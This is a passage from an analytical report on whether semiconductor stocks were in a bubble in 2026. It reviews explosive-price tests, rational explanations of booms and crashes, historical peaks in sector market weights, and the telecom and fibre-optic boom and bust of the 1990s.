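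The difference between a 36% fall and a 40% fall affects what the historical record implies about the next year and a half. Of the 21 American industries that crashed, 18 lost at least half their value from the peak, and the average loss was 60%. A 60% fall would take the SOX to about 5,850, close to its level in June 2024. If the SOX has joined that group, the worst may not be over, judging by the record. If it hasn't, it could still belong with the 19 run-ups that didn't crash, though it has already fallen further than any of those, whose largest falls averaged 20% and never exceeded 32%. The SOX would reach the 40% threshold for a crash if it ended a month about 6% below its 4 December close, and the two-year window for that runs until about the middle of 2028.

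### How tests for explosive prices work

Econometricians have tried to detect bubbles without choosing a run-up threshold. They look instead for explosive prices, whose gains tend to grow along with the price itself. The basic test fits this equation to the price history:

$$x_t = \mu + \delta x_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here $x_t$ is today's price, $x_{t-1}$ is yesterday's, $\mu$ is a constant drift and $u_t$ is the day's random shock. Researchers usually add a few recent price changes to absorb short-term momentum. If δ is 1, the price wanders from wherever it is. If δ is below 1, the price tends to return to some normal level. If δ is above 1, the price is explosive. With δ at 1.002 and no drift, a $100 share tends to gain 20 cents a day and a $300 share 60 cents.

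The procedure for finding the start and end of an explosive period goes like this:

1. Take an initial stretch of prices and estimate δ by least squares, which picks the values of μ and δ that make the squared errors as small as possible.
2. Multiply the number of days in the stretch by the amount by which the estimate exceeds 1. This is the test statistic.
3. Add one more day, estimate δ again, and repeat until the data run out.
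4. Date the start of the explosive period to the day when the statistic rises above a threshold, and the end to the later day when it falls below one.

Researchers find the thresholds by simulating many price series with δ set to 1 and recording how high the statistic rises by chance. They can't use an ordinary statistical table because estimates of δ tend to fall below 1 even when the true value is exactly 1, and their errors don't follow the usual bell curve.

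Phillips, Wu and Yu's 2011 version of this test assumes that daily shocks stay about the same size throughout. Chip shares violate this assumption badly because calm months alternate with volatile ones, and a burst of volatility can push the statistic over the threshold even when price growth isn't explosive. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, allow the size of the shocks to drift over time. They ran 1,000 simulations with shifting volatility at each sample length and set the starting threshold at the level that only a tenth of the simulated series exceeded, which is about log(*n*)/10 for *n* days of data.

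They also use a different threshold for the end of an episode, because by then the price has been through an explosive phase and a series with δ equal to 1 is no longer the right comparison. They simulated explosive series and arrived at an ending threshold of log(*n*)/2. To filter out blips, they count a start only if the statistic stays above the starting threshold for two months, and an end only if it stays below the ending threshold for one month.

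For 750 trading days, about three years, the starting threshold is 0.66 and the ending threshold is 3.3. Sarkar and Wells give the older test's single threshold as log(log(*n*))/100, or about 0.02 for the same period. Much of the difference between the two methods may therefore come from higher thresholds rather than from a subtler treatment of volatility.

### Results for Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom and Micron

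Sarkar and Wells applied both tests to twelve large technology companies. For 2022 to 2026, the older test classified eleven of the twelve as explosive, all but Tesla. Their own test picked out six: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Micron and the software company Palantir. Their results for the chip companies were:

| Company | Explosive in 2022–2026? | Dates of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes | November 2023 to September 2024 |
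| TSMC | Yes | From September 2025, unfinished |
| Micron | Yes | From October 2025, unfinished |
| Broadcom | Yes | Short-lived |
| ASML | No | Short-lived |

Sarkar and Wells's data end before the SOX reached its record in June 2026, so "unfinished" describes the episode as it stood that spring. The dates aren't firm either, because elsewhere in the same paper they date Nvidia's episode from January to August 2024.

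The paper calls the end of an episode a "collapse", but the price need not fall. Nvidia's "collapse" came in September 2024, but its shares reached about $147 that November and set a record in October 2026, so a shareholder who sold at the "collapse" would have sold far too early. The threshold for ending an episode is five times the one for starting it, so an episode can end while the statistic is still high enough to start a new one.

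The start of an episode is no better as a signal to sell. Sarkar and Wells date the Nasdaq's 1990s episode from April 1995, nearly five years before the peak, to September 2000, six months after it. Micron's episode began in October 2025, before its shares more than tripled in the spring rally. The two-month rule delays the signal further because a start can't be confirmed until the statistic has stayed high for that long.

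The results are also weaker evidence than the number of positives suggests. One in ten non-explosive series exceeds the test's threshold, so we would expect about one false positive among twelve companies if their prices were unrelated. Sarkar and Wells also calculated 95% confidence intervals for δ, and for most of the companies the interval included 1. Only Micron's interval lay entirely above 1. The test can also miss real episodes. In simulations it caught 98% of explosive periods that began early in the sample, but only about 64% of those that began halfway through. It also allows only one episode per share, which is a problem for Nvidia, whose price could have become explosive a second time.

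Sarkar and Wells found no explosive behavior in the Nasdaq index as a whole between 2020 and 2026. Whatever was happening in chip shares had not spread to the whole market, at least before the summer.

### Fama's objection

Anyone who calls chip shares too expensive is comparing their prices with a model of fair value, and Fama objects that the error may be in the model rather than the prices. Every test of whether a market is efficient (whether its prices make good use of the available information) therefore also tests the researcher's model. Wang and Chen call this the joint-test problem.

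Tests for explosive prices may not avoid this problem, even though they use only prices, because growing profits can also make a price explosive. The growth needn't be extreme. If a company's profits grow steadily and investors always pay the same multiple of them, growth of about 25% a year for three years is enough to push the statistic past 0.66, leaving out random shocks. Micron has the strongest statistical evidence of explosiveness, and its quarterly revenue grew from $11.32 billion to $54.23 billion in a year, according to EconoTimes. The test can't distinguish a price driven up by overexcited buyers from one driven up by explosive sales growth.

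A high chance of a crash doesn't prove that investors are making a mistake either. With a 53% chance of losing 42% and a 47% chance of gaining 46%, their expected return is about zero. That's a poor gamble, but a crash wouldn't prove that they had misjudged the odds. Greenwood and colleagues accept this point. Investors may reasonably bid up an industry's stocks on each piece of good news until some news disappoints them.

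### A rise and fall without a mistake

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi go further and show two different ways prices could rise and crash even if every investor reasoned perfectly.

In the simpler one, uncertainty about growth makes a share worth more. Take a company that pays out all its profits, and suppose investors want a return of 9% a year. If profits will grow at 5% a year forever, the shares are worth 25 times next year's profit. Suppose instead that nobody knows the growth rate, and that 2%, 5% and 8% are equally likely. The corresponding values are about 14, 25 and 100 times profit. They average 46, because 8% growth would add much more value than 2% growth would take away. If investors then learn that growth will be 5%, the average of the three rates, the shares fall 46%, from 46 to 25 times profit. That is a crash by the usual definition, even though nobody made an error.

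Their 2009 model, which Wang and Chen cite, adds a change in risk as a technology spreads. A new technology starts in a few companies and matters little to the rest of the economy, so investors can spread the risk across many holdings and don't demand much extra return for bearing it. Good news about the technology then raises expected profits, and the shares climb. But the same news makes it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, and after that a failure would hurt investors' other shares and their incomes too. Because they can no longer diversify the risk away, they demand a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay for any given profit. Near the point of adoption, this effect can outweigh the good news, and the shares fall even though the technology is succeeding.

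If profits grow 4% a year, a rise in the required return from 9% to 11% cuts the fair price from 20 times profit to about 14, a fall of 29%. Nobody could have profited by predicting the fall, because no one knew while the shares were rising whether the technology would succeed. The rise and fall looks inevitable only in hindsight, when people look at technologies that did succeed, such as railways and the internet.

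### Replies to Fama

Fama asks for evidence that falls are predictable, so Greenwood and colleagues leave fair value aside and test whether information available at the time forecast the crashes and the poor returns. They conclude that it did. The poor returns are also a problem for rational explanations like Pástor and Veronesi's. Investors who understand the risk should hold shares only if they expect to earn more than they would on Treasury bills. Yet after run-ups of 125% or more, American industries returned an average of 30 percentage points less than Treasury bills over the next two years.

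However, that result is based on 21 episodes and falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. It is some evidence against Fama, but a few more surviving industries could overturn it.

Another reply needs no model of value. If the same asset trades at two different prices, at least one of them must be wrong, whatever the asset is worth. Greenwood and colleagues regard such comparisons as a much better test of market efficiency than bubbles, and cite work by Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler on companies that sold shares in a subsidiary. In the best-known case, from March 2000, the networking company 3Com still owned nearly all of Palm, which made handheld computers, and planned to give its shareholders about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. Yet a 3Com share cost less than a single Palm share. No theory of growth or risk can explain that, so some technology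 prices in 2000 were wrong. The chip industry as a whole can't be tested this way, because investors can't buy its future profits in two forms with separate prices.

Investors can also check the profit forecasts used in a model of fair value against actual growth. Lamont did this for the S&P 500, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Since 1985 analysts have predicted average profit growth of 13% a year, and companies have delivered closer to 7%. By 2026 the long-term forecast had reached 20.2%, above the 2000 peak of 18.6%. These figures cover the whole index, and chip makers may do better than the average company. But a model that uses analysts' forecasts unadjusted will tend to make shares look cheaper than they are, and chip stocks looked cheap in late 2026 only in relation to such forecasts. Lamont allows that investors may look back from 2031 and find that the market was right.

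## What became of earlier sectors that took a record share of the market?

Railroads, energy, technology and financials have each made up an unusually large share of the American stock market, and each later lost much of that share. People who expect chip stocks to shrink often point to these cases. *The Semiconductor Climax Run*, a mid-2026 newsletter by the fund manager thierryvonarvy, compared chips with technology in 2000 and energy in 2008, and argued that such concentration has historically "marked something close to a peak". The sectors' market shares did peak, at least for some years, but some shareholders did well while their sector's share shrank, and technology's share later passed its old record.

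### Five peaks and what followed

| Sector and date | Weight then | Weight about ten years later | Sector's return | Market's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1900 | 63% | No comparable figure; under 1% by 2015 | $1 became $62,716 by end of 2014 | $1 became $39,134 |
| Energy, 1980 | About 28% | Under 15% (1990) | – | – |
| Technology, March 2000 | 34.5% | 16.3% (2008), 18.1% (2013) | −52% (2000–2009) | −9% |
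| Financials, 2006–2007 | 20% to 22% | 16.1% (2013), 19% of whole market (2018) | −4% (2007–2016) | +96% |
| Energy, mid-2008 | About 15% | 7% of whole market (2018) | +12% (2008–2017) | +126% |

The railroad figures come from a history of industries that Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton of London Business School wrote for Credit Suisse (2015). The ten-year returns are compounded from the yearly returns, including dividends, in S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Sector Performance Matrix*. They run from the start of a calendar year, so they miss the exact peak by a few months. S&P's sector classification goes back only to 1989, so there is no matching return for energy in the 1980s.

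The technology weights for 2000 and 2008 are S&P's own, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech sector deposes financials to reclaim top spot in S&P 500* (2008). CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, gives the peaks for financials and for energy in 1980. Energy's weight in 1990 was at most 14.7%, because Bespoke Investment Group's *Bespoke's S&P 500 Sector Weightings Report* lists industrials as the largest sector that year at 14.7%. The 2018 weights, reprinted by Hedge Fund Alpha, cover the whole American market and use a different classification, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

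In all three cases where ten-year returns can be compared, the sector did far worse than the market. Technology shareholders lost half their money over the decade, and energy shareholders made 12% while the market more than doubled.

Chip stocks have been through one of these cycles already. They peaked at about 7% of American market value in 2000, according to the Hedgeye estimate that 24/7 Wall St. published. For most of the 2000s and 2010s they made up 3% to 5% of the S&P 500, by the fund manager's count, before rising to more than double the old peak. (The same newsletter's figure of 22% for mid-2026 isn't a true weight, because it divides the value of the whole SOX, foreign companies included, by that of the S&P 500.)

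### How the weights fell

A sector's weight in the S&P 500 depends on its share of the index's profits and its P/E relative to the index. The fall in technology's relative P/E can account for most of the lasting drop in its weight. In March 2000 the sector traded at twice the P/E of the S&P 500, according to LPL Financial's *Technology Rules the Roost, But Where Have the Defensives Gone?* Losing that premium, with no change in its share of profits, would have cut technology's weight from 34.5% to about 17%. The weight fell further, to 12.8% in October 2002, then recovered to 17.7% by the end of 2003 and stayed near that level for a decade.

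Chip stocks had no such premium to lose in the autumn of 2026, since their forward P/E was already below the market's. Energy is a closer precedent in this respect. Global Financial Data's *200 Years of the United States Stock Market in One Graph* describes energy as dominating the market when fuel is scarce and shrinking when oversupply lowers prices. The sector's 1980 peak followed an oil price shock, and its 2008 peak came when oil was expensive again. If chip stocks' share of the market shrinks because a shortage ends and profits fall, the energy busts will have been a better guide than the technology bust.

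New companies joining the index have also reduced the weight of older sectors. In *Long-Term Returns on the Original S&P 500 Companies*, Siegel and Schwartz (2006) count 917 companies that joined between 1957 and 2003. In 1976 alone, S&P added 60 companies, which together made up 10.4% of the index. Forty of them were financial companies. S&P had previously left banks out, partly because most traded outside the main exchanges and timely prices were hard to get. A committee's decision therefore raised the weight of financials that year and lowered the weight of other sectors.

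Additions to the index can also push up a sector's weight near a peak. A company becomes a candidate when its market value is high, often when investors are keenest on its industry. Of the 125 technology companies that S&P added up to 2003, 36 joined in 1999 and 2000. Those that joined in 2000 then trailed the rest of the sector by 12% a year. Similarly, 12 of the 13 energy companies added in the 1980s lagged the index after the energy boom. Some of the poor return after a peak therefore comes from adding companies to the index at high prices.

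Sales of new shares have the opposite effect. They add to a sector's market value without helping its existing shareholders, so the sector's weight can understate their losses. Between the end of 2006 and the end of 2012, financial shares lost 49% while the S&P 500 gained 15%. If the companies and the number of shares had stayed the same, the sector's weight would have fallen from 22% to about 10%. Yet Bespoke Investment Group's *Historical S&P 500 Sector Weightings* lists financials at 16.1% in March 2013. The difference must have come mostly from new shares and new companies, and much of it was probably stock that banks sold to rebuild their capital after the 2008 crisis.

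### Shrinking sectors that paid well

Dividends also cause weights and returns to differ. When a company pays a dividend, the money no longer counts toward its market value, but the shareholder still has it. Suppose two sectors both return 10% a year. One pays 5% in dividends and grows by 5%, and the other pays 2% and grows by 8%. After 40 years, the first will have lost two thirds of its value relative to the second, although a shareholder who reinvested the dividends would have done equally well in either.

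Siegel and Schwartz found this effect on a large scale when they followed the companies in the original S&P 500 from March 1957 to the end of 2003. The market value of those that survived independently grew 6.44% a year, well below the 9.13% of the regularly updated index. But an investor who held the survivors and reinvested the dividends earned 11.31% a year, against 10.85% for the index.

Energy is the best example of a whole sector that lost market share but still beat the index. It shrank from 21.6% of the index to 5.8% between 1957 and 2003 but returned 11.32% a year, enough to turn $1 into about $152, compared with $125 for the index. Financials grew from under 1% to more than 20% over the same years and returned only 10.58% a year.

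Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, attributes such results to the price investors pay. In Knowledge at Wharton, he compares IBM with Standard Oil of New Jersey, now part of ExxonMobil, from 1950 to 2003. IBM's sales, profits and dividends per share all grew faster, but investors paid an average of 27 times profits for IBM and 13 times for Standard Oil. Standard Oil's shareholders could reinvest larger dividends at lower prices, and they earned 14.4% a year, while IBM's earned 13.8%. Siegel calls the tendency to overpay for fast growth the "growth trap".

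His energy result depends on the end date, however. Energy returned about 8% a year from 2004 to 2024 on S&P's figures, while the whole index returned about 10%. Over the two periods combined, $1 invested in 1957 grew to roughly $800 in energy and $990 in the index, so energy's earlier lead became a deficit of about a third of a percentage point a year. That deficit is still small given that the sector lost more than four fifths of its weight in the index.

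Railroads did better in the end, but their shareholders had to wait decades. From 1900 to 2014 railroad shares returned about 10.1% a year, compared with 9.6% for the market, even as the industry shrank from 63% of the market to almost nothing. Until the early 1970s they trailed badly as trucks, cars and airlines took their business, and in 1970 the Penn Central railroad failed in what was then the largest American bankruptcy. Dimson and his co-authors attribute the later recovery to prices that had fallen too low, along with mergers, deregulation and higher productivity. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) still shows railroads ahead of the market over the long run.

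The industries that displaced the railroads were worse investments. Someone who moved from railroads to airlines in 1934 would have had about a ninth as much money by 2014 as someone who stayed.

(Another version of the railroad story, in Crossing Wall Street's *The Future for Investors Is Bright*, has the industry falling from 21% of the S&P 500 in 1957 to 5%. The first number can't be right, because the whole industrials sector, to which railroads belong, made up only 12% of the index in that year. It may be the railroads' share of that sector.)

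Shrinking sectors do not reliably do well. Dimson and his co-authors have continuous records for 15 American industries since 1900, and ten of them, including coal, steel, textiles and shipbuilding, underperformed the market. Materials, which includes steel and chemicals, fell from 26% of the S&P 500 in 1957 to 3% in 2003 and returned only 8.2% a year.

Siegel and Schwartz measured the link across all ten sectors with a regression, which fits a straight line through the data:

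$$y = 0.001 + 0.0753\,x$$

Here *x* is the change in a sector's weight from 1957 to 2003 and *y* is its yearly return above or below the index's. The line predicts that a sector that lost 10 percentage points of weight would lag the index by about 0.65 points a year. It predicts a lag of 1.1 points for energy, which instead beat the index by about half a point. Changes in weight account for only 32% of the differences in return, and with ten sectors the link is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

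### Technology passed its old peak

Technology's weight in the market fell within two years of March 2000, then began a long climb in 2009. By the end of 2024, technology made up 32% of the broad index in Morningstar's *Are Stock Investors in for Another Tech Wreck?* (2025), just above that index's 2000 peak of 31%. In the S&P 500, its weight reached 39.4% in June 2026.

S&P's yearly returns imply that investors who bought the sector at the end of 1999 didn't get their money back until 2015, before adjusting for inflation, and didn't catch up with the S&P 500 until 2023. By the end of 2024 they had $7.29 for each dollar invested, compared with $6.39 in the index. The sector did eventually justify a large weight, but its shareholders trailed the wider market for more than twenty years.

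Energy was a longer-lasting exception. Topdown Charts' *Chart of the Week* shows the sector rising from about 3% of the market in 1912 to 18% in 1921, as cars spread. Its share then stayed roughly between 10% and 20% until the 1990s, apart from a surge around 1980. An investor in 1921 who expected energy's share to return to its average of the previous decade would have waited about seventy years.

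### What counts as a normal weight?

Technology's weight in the market was 38% at the end of June 2026. Its "normal" weight could be 3%, as in 1957, 6.3%, as in 1990, or about 15%, its average in the decade after the bust according to Topdown Charts. A return to each of these levels would imply a very different loss.

A sector's share of the market depends as much on how companies are classified as on the period chosen. CME Group reports that industrials made up 85% of the S&P 500 in 1957, while Siegel and Schwartz put them at 12% that year. CME uses the old label, which covered nearly every company that wasn't a railroad or a utility. Siegel and Schwartz use the modern sectors, which separate oil, steel, food, cars and computers. A chart that joined the old label to the new one would show a false collapse in industrials' share.

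Modern sector definitions also change. Reuters calculated that technology made up more than half of the S&P 500 in June 2026 if Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are included. Index firms now class Amazon as a retailer and the other two as communications companies, but all three would probably have counted as internet stocks in 2000. Technology's share in 2026 was therefore either slightly or far above its old record, depending on the definition.

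Index rules also affect a sector's peak share. David Blitzer, who ran S&P's index committee, told InvestmentNews in *S&P 500 evolves to reflect makeup of the economy* that requiring companies to be financially viable had held technology to 33% of the index in 2000. He thought it would otherwise have been 35% to 37%. The uncertainty is much larger for the nineteenth century. Credit Suisse's historians put railroads at 63% of the market in 1900, but Global Financial Data puts all transport companies together at only 38%.

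Chips have the same problem, since estimates of their weight a decade ago range from 2% to 4%. But they may not return to an old average if the industry has become permanently more important. After its bust, technology settled at a little under half its peak weight, still two and a half times its weight in the early 1990s. If chips fell by the same proportion from their 19% weight in June, they would settle at around 8% to 10%.

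Whether the sector's weight settles at 9% or 4% makes a great difference to shareholders. From roughly 13% in early December 2026, a drop to 9% would require chip shares to fall about a further 34% if the rest of the market didn't move, while a drop to 4% would require a 72% fall. One precedent isn't enough to forecast that the weight will settle at 9%, but there is no better reason to treat 4% as normal.

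### Few cases, chosen because they peaked

The five rows in the table overlap, so they cover perhaps four separate episodes. Energy appears twice, and its second peak came within two years of the peak in financials. Both were followed by the same financial crisis. The chip peak of 2000 was part of the technology peak, so it adds almost nothing. If a sector had only a 50% chance of a large loss of weight within ten years, four out of four would still happen one time in sixteen.

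Sector weights must add up to 100%, so one sector's weight can rise because another's falls. Financials rose from 12.9% of the S&P 500 in March 2000 to 19.5% in October 2002, becoming the largest sector, even though financial shares returned −2% from the start of 2000 to the end of 2002. Their weight grew mainly because technology shares had collapsed. A sector can therefore reach a record weight without a run-up in its share prices, and grouping such cases with technology in 2000 obscures that difference.

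The way people choose the cases is a more serious problem. A peak is the highest point that a weight reaches, so whatever comes afterwards must be lower. Even if sector weights moved at random, a list of their peaks would show a fall every time. CME Group observes that reversion followed each of the earlier concentrations it describes, but this was almost guaranteed, because nobody lists a sector as a past peak until its weight has fallen. An investor also couldn't have used the list at the time, since a peak looks like any other new high until the weight falls.

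A fairer test would fix a threshold in advance and include every sector that crossed it. With a threshold of 15% of the market, technology crossed in the 1990s, more than doubled its weight and then fell back below 15%. It crossed again in 2009 and was at 38% about 17 years later. Energy crossed around 1921 and kept a weight of 10% or more for most of the century. These three cases show no clear pattern. A full test would need consistent weights for every sector over a century or more, which are hard to build because sector classifications have changed. The study by Greenwood and colleagues applies a similar test to prices, identifying each run-up before the outcome is known.

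At the start of each year from 1900 to 2014, Dimson and his co-authors ranked all the American and British industries in their data by the previous year's return, sorted them into five groups and measured each group's return over the year ahead. In both countries, the industries that had recently done best tended to keep outperforming those that had done worst. They then ranked industries by either dividend yield or the ratio of book value to market value. Cheap industries returned more than expensive ones, and differences in volatility did not explain the gap. Neither ranking used an industry's share of the market, so the results don't directly test whether industries with an unusually large share later lose it. They do suggest that a high price relative to dividends or book value is a better warning of poor returns than a recent rise.

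## How did the telecom and networking boom of the 1990s turn into a bust?

Between 1995 and 2000, American telephone and internet carriers more than doubled their yearly investment because they expected internet traffic to overwhelm their networks. Traffic was doubling about once a year, faster than in any other communications service, but much of the industry had prepared for it to double every three or four months. The carriers had also borrowed much of the money they invested. When they couldn't earn enough to pay the interest, they stopped buying equipment, and the makers of that equipment and its parts lost most of their value. Worldwide, the industry ran up more than $1 trillion of debt and its shares lost $4 trillion in value, according to Noam (2006).

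### New carriers and a race to build

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let new companies compete with the Baby Bells, the regional monopolies that ran most local telephone service. Many newcomers planned to lease the Baby Bells' lines and sell phone and internet service over them. Other companies built long-haul networks of fibre-optic cable to carry traffic between cities. The law was not the only cause of the boom, which had begun a few years before it passed.

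Capital spending by listed American carriers rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, as Doms (2004) found in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, a study for the San Francisco Federal Reserve. Spending by long-haul carriers rose and fell the most. The number of companies with nationwide fibre networks grew from four in 1990 to ten in 2000. The country's fibre routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000.

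Doms gives several reasons why sensible companies might together build far too much. One network that reaches twenty cities is worth more than two that reach ten each, so each carrier had reason to build a large one. Each also hoped to finish first and take the market before its rivals were ready. By the early 2000s, Chicago and Minneapolis each had twenty long-haul carriers, up from about five each in 1990.

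A correct traffic forecast did not save Global Crossing, which laid the first transatlantic cable not owned by a group of established phone companies. Its business plan correctly assumed that traffic would double each year, but also assumed that competitors would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Competitors got all three, many of them drawn in by much wilder traffic forecasts, and Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002.

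### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

In 1998 a US Department of Commerce report stated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The figure came from a telephone interview with someone at the market-research firm J.D. Power, according to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), and Commerce officials kept repeating it in speeches.

The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days had been roughly true for a short time. Traffic on the main American backbone networks grew from about 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to 1,500 in December 1996, doubling about every 112 days, but growth then slowed. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimated the actual traffic. Both men worked at AT&T's research laboratory, and Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician, became the best-known critic of the 100-day claim. The table compares their estimates, and one for 2001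 from Odlyzko's *Traffic Growth and Network Spending*, with the traffic that doubling every 100 days from the end of 1996 would have produced.

| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | With a doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |
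| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 470 million |

The estimates have wide ranges because most carriers kept their traffic figures secret. Even so, by the end of 2000 the claim was wrong by a factor of at least a thousand.

Simple arithmetic was enough to check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had grown that fast from the end of 1994, each of America's 150 million internet users would have been receiving about 5 megabits a second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most users then had modems that could receive at most 28 kilobits a second, and were online for less than an hour a day. Yet late in 2000 James Crowe, head of the long-haul carrier Level 3, was still telling financial analysts that traffic doubled every three or four months and that the supply of fibre could not possibly keep up. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko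 thought the belief in such rapid growth had helped to inflate the shares of optical-networking companies.

Part of the confusion came from mixing up traffic with capacity. When managers at UUNet, the internet subsidiary of the carrier WorldCom, spoke of a doubling every 100 days, they were mostly describing their own network's capacity, as Odlyzko (2010) explained in *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list. A later summary on the same list, also headed *off-topic*, adds that equipment shortages had held back construction in the mid-1990s. Carriers caught up in 1997 and 1998, and the rapid building made the claim about traffic easier to believe.

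### Would demand fill whatever the carriers built?

Optimists' fallback argument was that users would soon fill any new capacity. Britain's academic network, JANET, seemed to prove this in May 1998, when it doubled the capacity of its link to the United States to 90 megabits a second. A press release reported afternoon traffic above 80 megabits a second.

Coffman and Odlyzko found from daily statistics that traffic from the United States had risen by less than a third. The link's capacity had grown faster, so the share in use dropped from nearly 60% on working days to about 35%. Some users had been waiting for more capacity, but far too few to fill it.

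The Swiss academic network has a longer record. Traffic on its link from the United States grew at a steady 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001, while the link's capacity grew by 165% a year. When the network tripled the capacity of a badly congested link at the end of 1998, traffic grew faster for a short time, then returned to its usual growth rate. Both networks are academic, and their individual users don't pay by the byte, so they can't show how businesses or households would have responded to lower prices. But they are evidence against the idea that new capacity creates its own demand within months.

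### Capacity grew 500-fold and demand fourfold

Before 1996, each strand of fibre carried a single beam of light. New optical equipment then allowed carriers to send many colours of light down the same strand, each with its own stream of data, a technique called dense wavelength-division multiplexing. Doms records how quickly it improved:

- In 1996 a leading system carried 8 colours at 2.5 gigabits a second each, or 20 gigabits in all.
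- In 2000 a leading system carried 160 colours, or 400 gigabits.
- By 2004 each of the 160 colours could carry 10 gigabits, for a total of 1,600.

Between 1996 and 2000, a carrier could increase its capacity twentyfold without digging new trenches, which was bad for companies that had just borrowed money to dig them.

According to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, the potential capacity of long-distance fibre grew around 500-fold from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, while demand grew only about fourfold. Capacity grew this much because the length of fibre increased about fivefold and the amount each strand could carry increased about a hundredfold.

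The fourfold figure looks odd at first, because internet traffic itself grew about sixteenfold in those four years. But the internet used only a tenth of long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997. Telephone calls used 45% and grew by 10% a year, and companies' private data lines used another 45% and grew by 40%. Total demand after four years, as a multiple of demand at the start, was therefore

$$0.45 \times 1.1^4 + 0.45 \times 1.4^4 + 0.10 \times 2^4 \approx 4.0$$

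If internet traffic had instead doubled every four months, it would have grown eightfold each year. The last term would have been 0.10 × 8⁴, or about 410, so total demand would have grown more than 400-fold. The industry ended up with roughly the capacity it would have needed if the forecasts had been right. Odlyzko concluded that the technology had delivered what unrealistic business plans had called for.

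The 500-fold estimate is rough, and it assumes all the fibre had the best equipment attached, which most of it lacked. With Doms's twentyfold improvement instead of the hundredfold one, capacity rises 100-fold, which is still 25 times the growth in demand.

### How much of the fibre was dark?

Dark fibre is fibre that carriers have laid but not connected to working equipment. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* cites an estimate that 95% of American fibre was dark in 2001. Another common figure is that only 2.7% was in use by 2002.

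These percentages make the waste look worse than it was. Most of the cost of a fibre route is digging the trench, and adding strands later would mean digging again. A carrier that expects any growth will therefore install many more strands than it needs now. For the same reason, carriers often laid four conduits and pulled fibre through only one. Doms concludes that a low share of fibre in use doesn't show that carriers were irrational.

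Estimates of what fibre networks cost can be even rougher than the dark-fibre figures. ISE Magazine suggests that companies spent perhaps $2 trillion on them from 1995 to 2000. Doms's figures imply that listed American carriers can't have spent much more than $700 billion in total over those six years, including on mobile-phone networks.

Dark fibre is different from light use of the working network, though people confuse the two. Odlyzko (2003) reports in *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way* that internet backbones ran at only 10% to 15% of capacity, while the telephone network averaged over 30%. Such light use was normal and likely to last, because users want fast responses at busy moments and carriers have to add capacity in large steps. Price changes are better evidence of a glut than light use of the network.

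### Falling prices and fixed interest

Carriers earned very little per byte of internet traffic. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that they earned under $25 billion in 2000 from connecting American users to the internet. Mobile phone service brought in $49 billion while carrying less than a tenth as much traffic. A byte of mobile conversation earned at least 25 times as much as a byte of internet traffic. The whole telephone industry took in about $300 billion, so even a rapidly growing internet could support only a limited amount of debt.

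Many networks ran between the same cities, and one carrier's bandwidth was much like another's, so carriers competed on price. By a commonly quoted estimate, the cost of bandwidth fell about 90% within four years of the crash. In August 2002, Odlyzko described backbone transport as a commodity and thought overcapacity was undermining revenues.

A carrier can go bankrupt even as its traffic grows. Suppose it takes in $300 million a year, spends $120 million on running its network and owes $120 million in interest. If its traffic doubles but the price falls by 70%, its revenue drops to $180 million. After running costs, that leaves $60 million, which covers only half the interest.

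When a carrier goes bankrupt, its network keeps running because switching it off would lose money. New owners can buy the network for a fraction of what it cost, and with little debt they can undercut carriers still paying for theirs. The satellite-phone company Iridium was an early and extreme case. It invested about $6 billion, filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, and was eventually sold to private investors for $25 million, according to Caslon, an Australian consultancy.

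The new local carriers started to fail in large numbers in 2000 and 2001. In July 2002 WorldCom, which had hidden billions of dollars of costs through accounting fraud, filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Fraud made that failure larger and more sudden, but many honest carriers with similar debts failed too.

### Why equipment orders stopped

Coffman and Odlyzko found that traffic growth was remarkably stable from 1997 to 2000. They checked because some analysts had blamed the crash on a slowdown. Investors had instead realized that the capacity in place and under construction far exceeded the traffic.

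Equipment makers are more exposed to such a mistake than carriers are, because their sales depend on how much capacity carriers add. Suppose traffic needs 100 units of capacity and a carrier expects twelvefold growth over the next year, so it orders another 1,100 units. If traffic only doubles each year, the carrier then has enough capacity for more than three and a half years and doesn't need to order any more during that time, even though its traffic keeps growing.

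Carriers kept buying some equipment, but spending by the new local carriers fell by nearly 80% from 2000 to 2002. Doms estimates that telecom companies accounted for most of the growth in American spending on information technology in 2000, and for more than two thirds of the fall in 2001. The exact shares depend on several assumptions, such as how far telecom investment fell in 2001. Company accounts show a 25% fall, while a government survey shows only 7%. Doms thinks the larger fall is more plausible, given the bankruptcies and the equipment makers' results.

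The overspending was concentrated in a few industries. A Federal Reserve model based largely on the falling price of equipment explained most of the growth in technology investment from 1994 to 1998, but for 1999 it predicted growth of 14.7% when the actual figure was 20.5%. Productivity also kept improving after 2000, which is hard to explain if American companies in general had wasted their money on computers.

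### Lending customers the money to buy

Equipment makers had supported some of the weakest buyers through vendor financing, in which a supplier lends a customer money to buy the supplier's products. The supplier records a sale at once but has received only a promise to pay. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both the loan and the customer's future orders.

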